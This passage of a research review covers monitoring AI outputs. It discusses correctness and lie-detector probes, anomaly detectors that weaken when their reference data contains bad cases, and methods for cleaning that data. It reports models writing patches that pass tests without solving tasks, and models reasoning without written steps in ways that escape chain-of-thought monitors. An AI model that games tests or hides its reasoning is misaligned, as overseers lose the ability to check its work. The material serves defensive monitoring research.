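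Among 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe gave the right answer the better score 74% of the time. The difficulty of the question cannot explain this, but how early each answer states its conclusion might. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the right answer usually stated its conclusion later than the wrong one. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs correctly when the right answer concluded later, but only 52% of the rest. A simple classifier given the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe. On grade-school mathematics, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is compatible with chance.

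A more useful test for catching bad cases would compare two right answers to the same question, one reached by sound reasoning and the other by luck. A signal that separates hasty wrong answers from careful right ones might also separate these two, but Kirin's labels can't be used to check this because both answers would have the same label.

Kirin also found that some earlier correctness labels had instead recorded whether a solution fit within the token limit. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers to grade-school problems counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers did. A probe trained on the 224-token labels could do well by predicting which solutions would exceed the limit.

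Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) prove in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that if the builder labels every step of a solution by whether its final answer is correct, the best possible probe outputs the chance that the answer will be right, given the activations so far. A solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument counts as a success. In tests on hard mathematics problems, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, while eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or went back over it, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

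They also tried to find the step that ruined each wrong solution by restarting the model from many points and looking for the step after which it almost never recovered. In ten runs on 2,289 such solutions by a four-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find this step never beat a rule that always picked the point a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. The rule did well because the step usually came late. In a smaller test, probes trained on final answers did worse than the rule.

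The activations may still contain the location of the error. An average of five probes did beat the length rule in one of two versions of the experiment. The researchers also read some activations from slightly too early in the solution and used only a few restarts to identify the fatal steps.

The same work also shows how much training can matter by comparing wrong solutions that contain a fatal step with wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued. The probe trained on final answers gave the solution with the fatal step a higher predicted chance of being right in 76% of comparisons. A second probe, which read the same activations but learned from how often restarted solutions succeeded, did so in only 40%. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not explain all of the reversal.

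### Accurate labels and the model's knowledge

The same problem affects probes meant to detect when a model is lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on examples where truth conflicted with something that normally accompanies it. In one test, the prompt asks for the answer to a sum in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears in square brackets. A probe that has learned to detect instruction-following will score the wrong answer as more truthful.

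One of the other two tests made the false answer more likely than the true one in context, and the other gave the model a character who privately believed something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three. This suggests that a builder can remove a confound by including training examples where it doesn't match the property the probe should detect. For a correctness probe, those examples would be right answers from unsound work, labelled as unsound, and the correctness check can't supply such labels.

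Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, make a more basic objection. Researchers label statements true or false according to the facts, but the model may have no information about them. For example, the statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no reason to accept or reject it. A probe trained on such labels partly learns the researchers' view of the world instead of the model's. Its scores are also hard to interpret, since a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe works poorly.

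This mismatch may not matter much to a builder who only wants to predict whether answers are right, but it matters a great deal for finding lucky guesses, which are true answers for which the model had little support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained a probe with three classes: true, false and neither. Their "neither" examples used invented names, as in the claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate. Across 16 models, the activations contained a distinct signal for this third class. A probe might similarly learn to recognise guessing from labelled examples. But an invented city may stand out because its name is unfamiliar, which would not help a probe recognise a guess about a real one.

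## How detectors decline as contamination rises

Most of the loss calculations so far assume bell curves and bad cases of one chosen kind. Experimenters can measure a loss directly by adding known anomalies to a detector's training data as if they were normal, then testing the detector on clean data. The recent experiments mostly use readings from machines, but their detectors, like the monitors in earlier sections, learn what is normal from accepted examples.

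### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained eleven detectors on records from a water-treatment test plant. Each record has 44 measurements, and about 12% of the records were made while the plant was under attack. The detectors were meant to learn from normal records alone, but the researchers added attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal ones, so attacks made up at most about 9% of the final set. They scored each detector by its F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks it caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

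With clean training data, the best detector was a neural network that reconstructs sequences of 30 records. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack records cut its F1 score from 0.881 to 0.440. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, fell from 0.876 to 0.398. A method based on the angles between records fell from 0.874 to 0.305, and a detector that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training record fell from 0.848 to 0.335. In their worst conditions, the last three detectors scored between 0.20 and 0.22, compared with 0.22 for flagging every record.

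Other detectors barely changed. Principal component analysis (PCA), which reconstructs each record from the main directions of variation, started at 0.813 and lost at most 0.045. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal records, lost at most 0.068. The isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores a record by how few splits separate it from the rest, had no measurable loss. Each of its trees is built from only 256 records, so at 1% contamination a tree's sample contains two or three attacks, which are still easy to isolate.

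These stable detectors were already worse on clean data, where the isolation forest missed 42% of attack records and the local outlier factor missed 14%.

Ozbek and colleagues conclude that clean performance alone cannot predict robustness. In their results, detectors that did better on clean data tended to lose more, and the five best had the five largest losses. These detectors started from higher scores, so they had more to lose. Sensitivity to fine local detail probably also makes a detector both more accurate on clean data and quicker to learn a few attacks as normal. A builder who picked the detector with the best clean score would have seen its F1 halve at 1% contamination.

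The minimum covariance determinant, a robust estimator, lost up to 0.126, more than ordinary PCA did. This happened even though 9% contamination is well below the estimator's usual breakdown point.

The experiment's design probably made detector performance fall more steeply. For most detectors, the researchers split the records between training and testing at random, so an attack record in the test set could have near-copies, from moments earlier or later, among the attack records they added to the training set. The nearest-neighbour detector used a sample of 50,000 training records. At 1% contamination, that sample would contain about 500 attack records, and a new attack looks normal if as few as five of them are nearby. The closest equivalent for an AI monitor is an error that recurs on the same tasks.

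When the researchers instead added the attack records closest to the centre of the normal data, the same neighbour-based detectors generally declined less at low contamination rates but failed badly at 10%. Presumably those records resembled only some of the attacks in the test set. Adding slight noise to normal records did almost no harm.

The researchers also chose every threshold on clean, labelled data. A builder who took the threshold from the contaminated set would lose further detections.

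### Trucks, servers and time series

A detector that tolerates contamination in one kind of data may not tolerate it in another. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a 2026 comparison for industrial maintenance, Donné, Davis and colleagues measured how nine methods declined on truck failure records and server machine readings as contamination rose. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all detection rates.

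The isolation forest was stable again on the truck data, losing 6% of its starting AUPRC at 25% contamination. On the server data it lost 33% at 28% contamination, more than a simple autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) did. The one-class support vector machine, which was steady on the water data, lost 52% on the truck data.

These losses are measured against training data that already contained anomalies, 1.7% for the trucks and 4.5% for the servers. Donné and colleagues raised the rate by removing normal examples, so part of each loss may come from having less data. Raising the truck rate from 1.7% to 6.4% meant discarding about three quarters of the training set.

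Gao, Lan and colleagues (2026) present CAPS in *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing*. The method adds simulated anomalies to reference windows (short stretches of a time series) and trains a network to find them. For each of 17 series, they kept the size of the reference set fixed at 100 windows and replaced up to 30 with anomalous windows from other series.

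One of the four measures is VUS-PR, a relative of AUPRC adapted to anomalies that last for a stretch of time. It fell from 34.1 to 31.2 when 1% of windows were contaminated, and to 26.7 when 30% were, so the first 1% of contamination accounted for nearly 40% of the total drop. But ordinary F1 was slightly higher at 30% contamination than at 5%, so small differences between neighbouring rates probably mean little.

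The decline was much gentler than the worst declines on the water data. One likely reason is that the bad windows came from other series, so the test data contained fewer close copies of them.

The table collects the main results. The measures differ, so losses are comparable only within one data set.

| Data | Detector | Contamination rate | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment | Local outlier factor | 1% | F1 | 0.48 (from 0.88) |
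| Water treatment | Nearest neighbours | 1% | F1 | 0.51 (from 0.85) |
| Water treatment | Sequence autoencoder | 1% | F1 | 0.44 (from 0.88) |
| Water treatment | Autoencoder | 9% | F1 | 0.30 (from 0.87) |
| Water treatment | PCA | up to 9% | F1 | at most 0.05 (from 0.81) |
| Water treatment | Isolation forest | up to 9% | F1 | none (from 0.73) |
| Trucks | Autoencoder | 6%; 25% | AUPRC, relative to 1.7% contamination | 21%; 30% |
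| Trucks | Isolation forest | 6%; 25% | AUPRC, relative to 1.7% contamination | 1%; 6% |
| Trucks | One-class support vector machine | 6%; 25% | AUPRC, relative to 1.7% contamination | 12%; 52% |
| Servers | Autoencoder | 8%; 28% | AUPRC, relative to 4.5% contamination | 16%; 27% |
| Servers | Isolation forest | 8%; 28% | AUPRC, relative to 4.5% contamination | 6%; 33% |
| Servers | One-class support vector machine | 8%; 28% | AUPRC, relative to 4.5% contamination | 9%; 38% |
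| Time series | CAPS | 1%; 10%; 30% | VUS-PR | 2.9; 4.6; 7.4 points (from 34.1) |

### Why the first few bad cases can matter most

Wu, Zhao and Tian, in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Contamination in Deep Anomaly Detection*, explain how bad cases in the training data make a neural detector treat similar bad cases as normal. If training proceeds in small steps, the detector's final score for a new input is approximately its score before training plus one term for each training example. Each term depends on how similarly the example and the new input would change the network's weights. Examples that resemble the new input lower its anomaly score, so training on a bad case lowers the scores of similar bad cases.

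They also consider an ideal detector that reproduces the training mixture exactly and scores each case by the logarithm of its probability. They prove that the average gap between good and bad cases shrinks as contamination rises. The effect is easiest to see when the two groups don't overlap, because the gap is then

log[(1−ε)/ε] + H(bad) − H(good),

where H is the entropy of a group, a measure of how widely it spreads. The first term has no upper limit as ε approaches zero. It is 4.6 at 1% contamination, 2.6 at 7%, 1.0 at 26% and zero at 50%, so most of the damage comes early.

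When bad cases resemble one another, their entropy is low, and the gap can close well before contamination reaches 50%. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each following a bell curve, and the bad cases form one group far from the good cases. At 7% contamination, the gap disappears if the bad cases' spread is 2.6% narrower than the good cases' in every feature. No monitor fitted to 1,000 examples could reproduce the mixture this precisely. PCA is too simple to reproduce the mixture at all, which may be why it declined so little on the water data.

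The server data seem to suggest the opposite. Donné and colleagues found that the autoencoder tended to lose more performance on machines with scattered anomalies than on those with tightly grouped ones (a correlation of 0.40). They suggest that scattered anomalies more broadly distort what the autoencoder learns as normal. It is also possible that the autoencoder was already missing tightly grouped anomalies at the starting rate of 4.5%, so it had less performance left to lose. The correlation explains only 16% of the variation between machines and doesn't account for how far the anomalies lie from the normal data.

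### Training on data known to be mixed

A builder who suspects contamination can use iterative refinement, which means training a detector, scoring the training examples with it, dropping the highest-scoring ones and training again. After several rounds, the remaining examples should be cleaner. Donné and colleagues tested one such method, SRR. On the truck data, its AUPRC was 7% higher at 25% contamination than at the starting level, while the plain autoencoder's was 30% lower. On the server data, SRR's AUPRC fell 23% at 28% contamination, only slightly less than the autoencoder's.

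A variant called WIRACAD gives poorly reconstructed examples less weight instead of dropping them. This suits gradual wear, where there is no clear line between normal and abnormal. On records of wear in ship engines, dropping examples lowered AUPRC from the plain autoencoder's 0.77 to 0.62, but down-weighting them left it at 0.77. WIRACAD may train between 12 and 50 autoencoders for one result, which makes it slow.

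SRR requires a setting for what share of the outputs to drop. Donné and colleagues tried values from 2% to 20% and used labels to choose among them, which someone building a monitor usually couldn't do. If 70 of 1,000 outputs were bad, dropping 2% in total would leave at least 50 bad ones, while dropping 20% would remove at least 130 good ones.

Dropped examples also teach the detector nothing. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, introduced a method that learns from suspected bad cases. It uses two losses with opposite effects. For example, the loss for normal cases might be the squared distance from a centre, which pulls them inwards, and the loss for bad cases might be one divided by that squared distance, which pushes them out. The builder supplies an assumed contamination rate, and training then repeats these steps:

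1. Score each training example by its normal loss minus its bad-case loss.
2. Label the highest-scoring share as bad, using the assumed contamination rate.
3. Adjust the network to lower the normal loss on the other examples and the bad-case loss on the suspects.

If each step is exact, the total loss never rises, so the process settles on a set of labels, though not necessarily the correct ones.

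Qiu and colleagues first tested latent outlier exposure with the correct contamination rate. With 10% contamination in a collection of small photographs, an ordinary detector lost 4.4 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) compared with clean training. Dropping suspect examples reduced the loss to 2.2 points, and latent outlier exposure reduced it to 0.8. On images of clothing, the three losses were 9.7, 5.6 and 1.8 points. When the assumed rate for the photographs was off by five percentage points, the performance of latent outlier exposure fell by at most 1.4%.

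Latent outlier exposure did much worse on surveillance video. At 20% contamination, it gave an AUROC of 59.6, compared with 76.0 for ignoring the contamination. A softer version, which treats each suspect case as half normal and half bad, gave 79.2. Qiu and colleagues warn that the original version can be overconfident in its labels. If it labels a good case bad, training pushes that case further from normal, which makes the same mistake more likely in the next round.

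Even assuming the correct contamination rate may not help a monitor much. If 7% of 1,000 outputs are bad and the builder assumes that rate, the method must label 70 outputs as bad in every round. The best detector achieved an AUROC of about 0.81 for Llama on the matching answers of Alice and Bob. At that AUROC, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the 70 highest-scoring outputs would include only about 23 bad cases and 47 good ones, so the method would train the monitor to flag about twice as many good cases as bad ones. However well the monitor ranked the outputs, assuming 12% would label at least 50 good cases as bad, and assuming 2% would leave at least 50 bad cases labeled "normal".

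Wu and colleagues avoid needing to know the contamination rate by adding a small set of labelled anomalies. Training lowers the scores of the contaminated data but raises the scores of the labelled anomalies, which get extra weight so that a few can offset many hidden anomalies in the contaminated data. This helps only with new anomalies that resemble the labelled ones. If the labelled anomalies also resemble normal cases, the detector will start to flag normal cases too.

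### Correcting the scores after training

Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, leave the contaminated detector as it is and correct its output. Their method, EPHAD, requires no estimate of ε and no access to the training data. It needs a second source of evidence about whether each case is normal, and computes

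corrected score = detector's normality score + evidence / β.

A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. For images, the evidence came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP compared each image with descriptions of normal and abnormal objects.

The correction's results depend heavily on the evidence it uses. At 10% contamination, it raised one detector's AUROC on the small photographs from 75.7 to 97.7, but CLIP alone reached 98.6, so the contaminated detector contributed nothing useful. On photographs of house numbers, where CLIP alone reached only 58.5, the correction lowered the same detector's score from 69.6 to 61.3. On a collection of industrial parts, a version of the correction scored 89.8, higher than both CLIP (86.3) and another detector (87.6).

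The builder has to choose β instead of a contamination rate. Patra and Ben Taieb suggest setting it automatically by comparing the confidence of the detector with that of the evidence on the test data. But their measure of confidence depends only on how each source ranks the cases, and it gives the same value for every ranking without ties. The rule would therefore set β to about 1 regardless of how good the evidence is.

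A correctness check cannot provide the evidence used to correct a monitor's scores, because every output in the reference set has already passed it. The check would add the same amount to each score and leave the ranking unchanged. An AI judge that reads the reasoning could provide more useful evidence, but its errors would affect the corrected scores.

### What carries over to language models

None of the contamination experiments above tested a monitor of a language model, and none of their anomalies had passed a correctness check. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in one respect, because it builds detectors from language-model activations using only safe examples. One of these detectors converts the activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and groups the safe examples into clusters.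 It then measures a new input's distance from the nearest cluster's centre, using only the features that are most often active.

On Llama 3 8B, this detector separated safe from unsafe inputs with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.913 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.972 for a probe trained on labelled examples of both kinds. These scores are for detectors with safe reference data. If the reference set contained a tight group of bad cases, the clustering step might give that group its own centre, and new bad cases of the same kind would then look normal. Whether this happens at 7% contamination would depend on the number of clusters and on how far the group lies from the others.

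Nearest-neighbour detectors failed on the water data, and the same failure should occur in monitors that repeatedly see the same tasks, if recurring errors lie close together in the monitor's features. For a monitor that mostly sees new tasks, the time-series test is probably a better guide, because its bad windows came from other series.

The sizes of the losses are less likely to carry over. Attacks on the water plant were easy to detect with clean data, so contamination could reduce the detectors' performance a lot. Bad cases with correct answers can be hard to separate from good ones even with a clean reference set, which leaves less room for performance to fall. The nearest-neighbour detector also had more than 1,000 records for each of its 44 measurements, while a reference set of 1,000 outputs has about one example for every four activations in a layer of 4,096. With so little data,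 sampling noise could hide the effect of a few bad cases or add to it.

Researchers could use the Alice and Bob models to test directly how contamination affects detectors. They could replace 1%, 2%, 7% or 26% of Alice's trusted answers with Bob's correct answers, keep the total fixed, and measure how well each detector finds Bob's other correct answers. They could run the test once with Bob's answers spread over many questions and once with them concentrated on a few.

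## Cleaning a reference set by checking the work

A builder who suspects contamination can check how the model reached the accepted answers, without relying on the monitor's scores. The builder should first measure the contamination rate, ε, because it determines how thorough the cleaning has to be.

### Measuring contamination

The simplest way to measure ε is to have reviewers audit a random sample. If they find seven bad cases in 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for ε is about 3% to 14%, which narrows to about 4.5% to 10.5% if they find 21 in 300.

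A builder who checks a sample of 300 outputs and finds no bad cases can be 95% confident that ε is below about 1%, because the chance of finding none is (1−ε)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when ε is about 1%. This limit matters for a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate, because a threshold set from contaminated scores misses many bad cases when ε is well above the false alarm rate. If the sample came from a reference set of only 1,000 outputs, the builder can be 95% confident that the whole set has at most eight bad cases.

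These figures assume the sampled outputs are independent. Errors can recur on the same tasks, though, so the builder should draw the sample from as many tasks as possible. Labelling only the highest-scoring outputs can improve a threshold, but it can't measure ε.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 2% of good cases, they will report about six bad cases in 300 outputs from a perfectly clean set. Let m be the share of bad cases that they miss and k the share of good cases that they accept. The rate they report is then

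r = (1−m)ε + (1−k)(1−ε),

and solving for ε gives

ε = (r + k − 1) / (k − m).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The correction applies to both human and AI reviewers, but using it requires estimating m and k from cases whose true status is known.

The AI panel that Ren and colleagues used to find shortcuts missed 39% of them and accepted 83% of clean solutions. In the example with 70 bad cases in 1,000, such a panel would flag 20% of the cases as bad. The correction recovers the true 7%, but only if k is accurate. Setting k at 80% would give 0.2%, and setting it at 86% would give 13%. Ren and colleagues estimated k from only about 190 clean solutions, so an error of three percentage points would not be surprising.

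*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when k − m is small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to build the labelled set that shortens the interval. At ε = 7%, an error in k changes the result about 13 times as much as an equal error in m, so most of the labelling effort should go to good cases.

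Missed cases also make a clean sample less reassuring. If reviewers miss 39% of bad cases and never reject good ones, finding no bad cases in 300 outputs puts an upper limit of 1.6% on ε, and they would have to read about 490 to bring the limit back to 1%. AI judges can miss far more. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested them on the work of transaction agents, and they caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. The reported defect rate on one data set was zero, and the paper concludes that the true rate cannot be inferred from such a result without independent human labels.

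People seem to review mathematics more reliably than AI judges do. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), human graders gave students' solutions the same mark 82% of the time and never disagreed severely, while every AI judge severely misjudged at least 26% of the solutions. The gap may be smaller for AI-written solutions, which are less idiosyncratic than students' work.

### What a second check achieves

The same two numbers determine how well a reviewer works as a filter. A share m of the bad cases stays in the set, along with a share k of the good ones, so the new contamination rate is

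εm / [εm + (1−ε)k].

Suppose a second check misses 20% of bad cases and keeps 90% of good ones. In the running example, it leaves 14 of the 70 bad cases and 837 of the 930 good ones. The cleaned set then has 851 outputs, 1.6% of them bad.

At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor now flags a new output if it would rank in the top eight when added to these 851. If the monitor scores every bad output above every good one, a new bad output is equally likely to take any of the top 15 places, so the detection rate is 8/15, or 53%, up from about 14% before the cleaning.

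The table repeats the calculation with error rates that Ren and colleagues measured for their panel and for an ordinary step checker.

| Check | Bad cases missed (m) | Good cases kept (k) | Bad and good cases left | New contamination rate | Detection rate with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 70 and 930 | 7% | 14% |
| Hypothetical check | 20% | 90% | 14 and 837 | 1.6% | 53% |
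| Panel of AI judges | 39% | 83% | 27 and 772 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Ordinary step checker | 15% | 47% | 10 and 437 | 2.3% | 36% |

The step checker leaves a cleaner set than the panel, but it discards more than half of the good cases.

A filter that misses a fraction m of the bad cases and keeps a fraction k of the good ones multiplies the ratio of bad to good cases by m/k, so a heavily contaminated set needs a much better check. Suppose the check keeps 90% of the good cases and must bring the contamination rate ε below 1%. If ε starts at 7%, the check can miss at most 12% of the bad cases. That limit falls to 2.6% if ε starts at 26%, the rate auditors found in SWE-Gym, and to 1.5% if it starts at 38%, the rate among one small model's mathematics answers.

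Two checks help most when they miss different cases. If each independently misses 20% of bad cases and keeps 90% of good ones, together they leave about three bad cases in the running example, or 0.4%. If both miss the same 14 bad cases, the second check only discards more good ones. Such overlap is a concern when models from one family write the solutions, the tests and the reviews.

Recurring errors can also spoil the result if the check misses just one of them. If the 70 bad cases come from seven errors, as in the earlier example, and the check catches every case of six, only ten bad cases remain. But those ten can fill the top eight places in the ranking. The monitor would then miss every new case of any error that scores lower, including errors that the check had removed completely.

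### Reading the solutions

Step-by-step human review can catch invalid arguments, unproved assumptions and answers without a derivation. The specialists who labelled solutions for Ren and colleagues asked whether a shortcut replaced an essential step, whether it avoided the skill the question was meant to test, and whether the reasoning established the answer independently. The last question matters most for a monitor because some shortcuts are sound.

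The share of bad cases a reviewer misses depends on the subject. The AI panel found 76% of the confirmed shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Most of the chemistry shortcuts were guessed answers. The model recalled a compound and used the data in the question only to confirm it, and a correct confirmation can easily look like a derivation. A builder who measured m on mathematics would badly overestimate how well the same panel could clean chemistry solutions.

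Mang and colleagues tried to make the reading more reliable by giving the reviewer a separate rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, which target the flaws in their catalogue. A rubric might require a solution to check the conditions for a formula or show how each step follows from earlier ones. A small model used the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10.

This model reached an F1 of 0.69 at finding unsound solutions with correct answers. A small model given only a list of the flaw types reached 0.55, and one that scored individual steps reached 0.38. Of the solutions that scored 0 against the rubric, 98.2% were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those that scored 10. Keeping only the solutions that scored 10 would not guarantee a clean reference set, although the share of unsound solutions left in it would be lower if fewer of the original solutions were unsound.

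Mang and colleagues also used the rubric scores as rewards in training. The new model produced 71% fewer Miracle Steps (50 instead of 175) and 51% fewer neglected preconditions than a model they rewarded only for correct answers. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to more detailed solutions.

The 71% figure describes what a model wrote after training, not the share of Miracle Steps that a rubric would remove from an existing set. Gemini wrote the rubrics and also judged the results, though a manual check found no sign that it favoured the new model. It is harder to rule out that training taught the model to write a convincing derivation around an answer it had recalled.

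### Running more tests

A builder can write extra tests for accepted programs and see which programs fail, but the tests may themselves be wrong. Rajan had an AI model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. One used the wrong import path, and another required the opposite of the documented behaviour. A builder who filtered a reference set with such tests would throw out good cases.

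Running each new test on the reference fix exposes these faults, but some of the remaining tests still don't reject the wrong patches they target. Rajan used an AI judge to predict whether each remaining test would reject its wrong patch. Execution could settle 42 of the cases where the judge predicted a rejection, and in 16 of them (38%) the wrong patch passed the test. In a run without the check against the reference fix, the judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. These are small samples from one family of models. Still, running a test on the wrong patch takes little compute and makes the judge's prediction unnecessary.

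With both checks in place, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith. Each test targets an error already found in one patch, but it may also catch the same error in other patches. On eight DeepSWE tasks, Rajan's tests for 12 wrong patches also rejected 19 other patches, out of 437 that had passed the original tests, though nobody has reviewed those 19.

Broader protection is harder. Zhang and colleagues turned the errors they had found in SWE-Gym patches into 493 new tests. They kept only tests that passed on the reference fix and on every patch they had not labelled wrong. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. Even if it rejected no good cases, a filter this weak would lower ε in the running example only from 7% to 5.3%.

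Even extensive manual repair can leave tests that accept wrong solutions. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then asked an AI model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. One of these patches was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

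Running a patch beside a reference fix can also filter out wrong patches, but it rejects valid alternatives. Among Rajan's 873 SWE-smith patches, discarding every one that behaved differently from the fix on a case described in the issue would remove the 60 wrong ones and 109 others, so k would be about 87%. Discarding every patch that behaved differently on any input would reduce k to 42%. m is unknown because the comparison doesn't show how many errors it missed.

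Comparing only the text of patches is an even cruder check. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches used different code from the developers' patches, so requiring an exact match would have rejected about a quarter of them. None of these checks can detect when the agent copied or recalled a correct patch.

### Altered questions

A builder can also filter outputs using altered questions, which help to expose recall. The model tries to solve several altered versions of a question, and the builder keeps the original output only if the model does well enough on them.

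Suppose a model that solved the original question soundly gets each new version right 90% of the time, while one that guesses among four options gets it right 25% of the time. If the results are independent and the builder requires at least two correct answers out of three, the check keeps 97% of the good cases and lets through 16% of the lucky guesses. Requiring all three lets through only 1.6% of the lucky guesses, but keeps only 73% of the good cases. A model that relies entirely on a memorised answer should nearly always fail either test.

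The check works less well on hard problems. If sound work succeeds only half the time, requiring two correct answers out of three discards half the good cases. An altered question also tests the model's ability rather than the particular output, so a model could pass even if it had recalled the original answer.

A quicker way to look for recall is to ask the model for an answer without any reasoning, as Mang and colleagues did. But the right answer was often among the model's most likely answers on ordinary problems too, so a filter based on this test would probably discard many good cases.

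### When only the easy cases survive

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that stricter test filtering disproportionately removed harder programming problems. Faulty tests are one likely reason. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of the tasks a small model never solved had a test that rejected correct patches, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

A monitor trained on few good outputs from hard tasks may treat such outputs as abnormal. Suppose half of all good outputs come from easy tasks and half from hard ones. The monitor's scores are normally distributed in each group with the same standard deviation, but the mean is one standard deviation higher for the hard group. A filter keeps 95% of the easy outputs, and the builder sets the threshold to flag 1% of all the outputs that remain.

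| Hard outputs that the filter keeps | False alarms on easy tasks | False alarms on hard tasks | False alarms overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| None | 1.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |

The builder might not notice the problem, because the monitor still flags 1% of the reference set. The filter could even look successful in mathematics, where bad cases are more common on hard problems. Removing those problems lowers ε even if the check can't distinguish sound work from unsound.

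Measuring k separately for easy and hard tasks would reveal the bias. If enough hard cases remain, the builder can also set a separate threshold for them.

Sometimes a task can be repaired instead of dropped. Many SWE-Gym tests rejected correct patches because the patches lacked something the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirements to the issues, and 184 of their 588 attempted repairs passed a new audit. The small model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts on the repaired tasks, while its average did not rise on unchanged tasks.

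Tidying the records of an agent's work can cause a similar bias. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* warns that cleaned records of successful runs often leave out failed actions, retries and recoveries. A monitor trained on such records could flag an agent that makes an ordinary mistake and corrects it.

### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Human review and rubrics depend on the model showing its work, which newer models have less need to do. The UK AI Security Institute published a study of this trend, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026). It reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

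One of the study's tests required models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Students taking the AIME have an average of 12 minutes per problem, so a model like GPT-6 Astra could probably solve many AIME problems soundly without writing any working for a reviewer to check.

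The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text.

A reviewer who rejects every correct answer that lacks a derivation will therefore discard more and more sound work, but accepting all such answers will still let in guesses and recalled answers.

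Altered questions and extra program runs are less affected, since they test answers instead of written reasoning. They can show that a model is able to solve similar problems, but the model may still have recalled the answer in the reference set.
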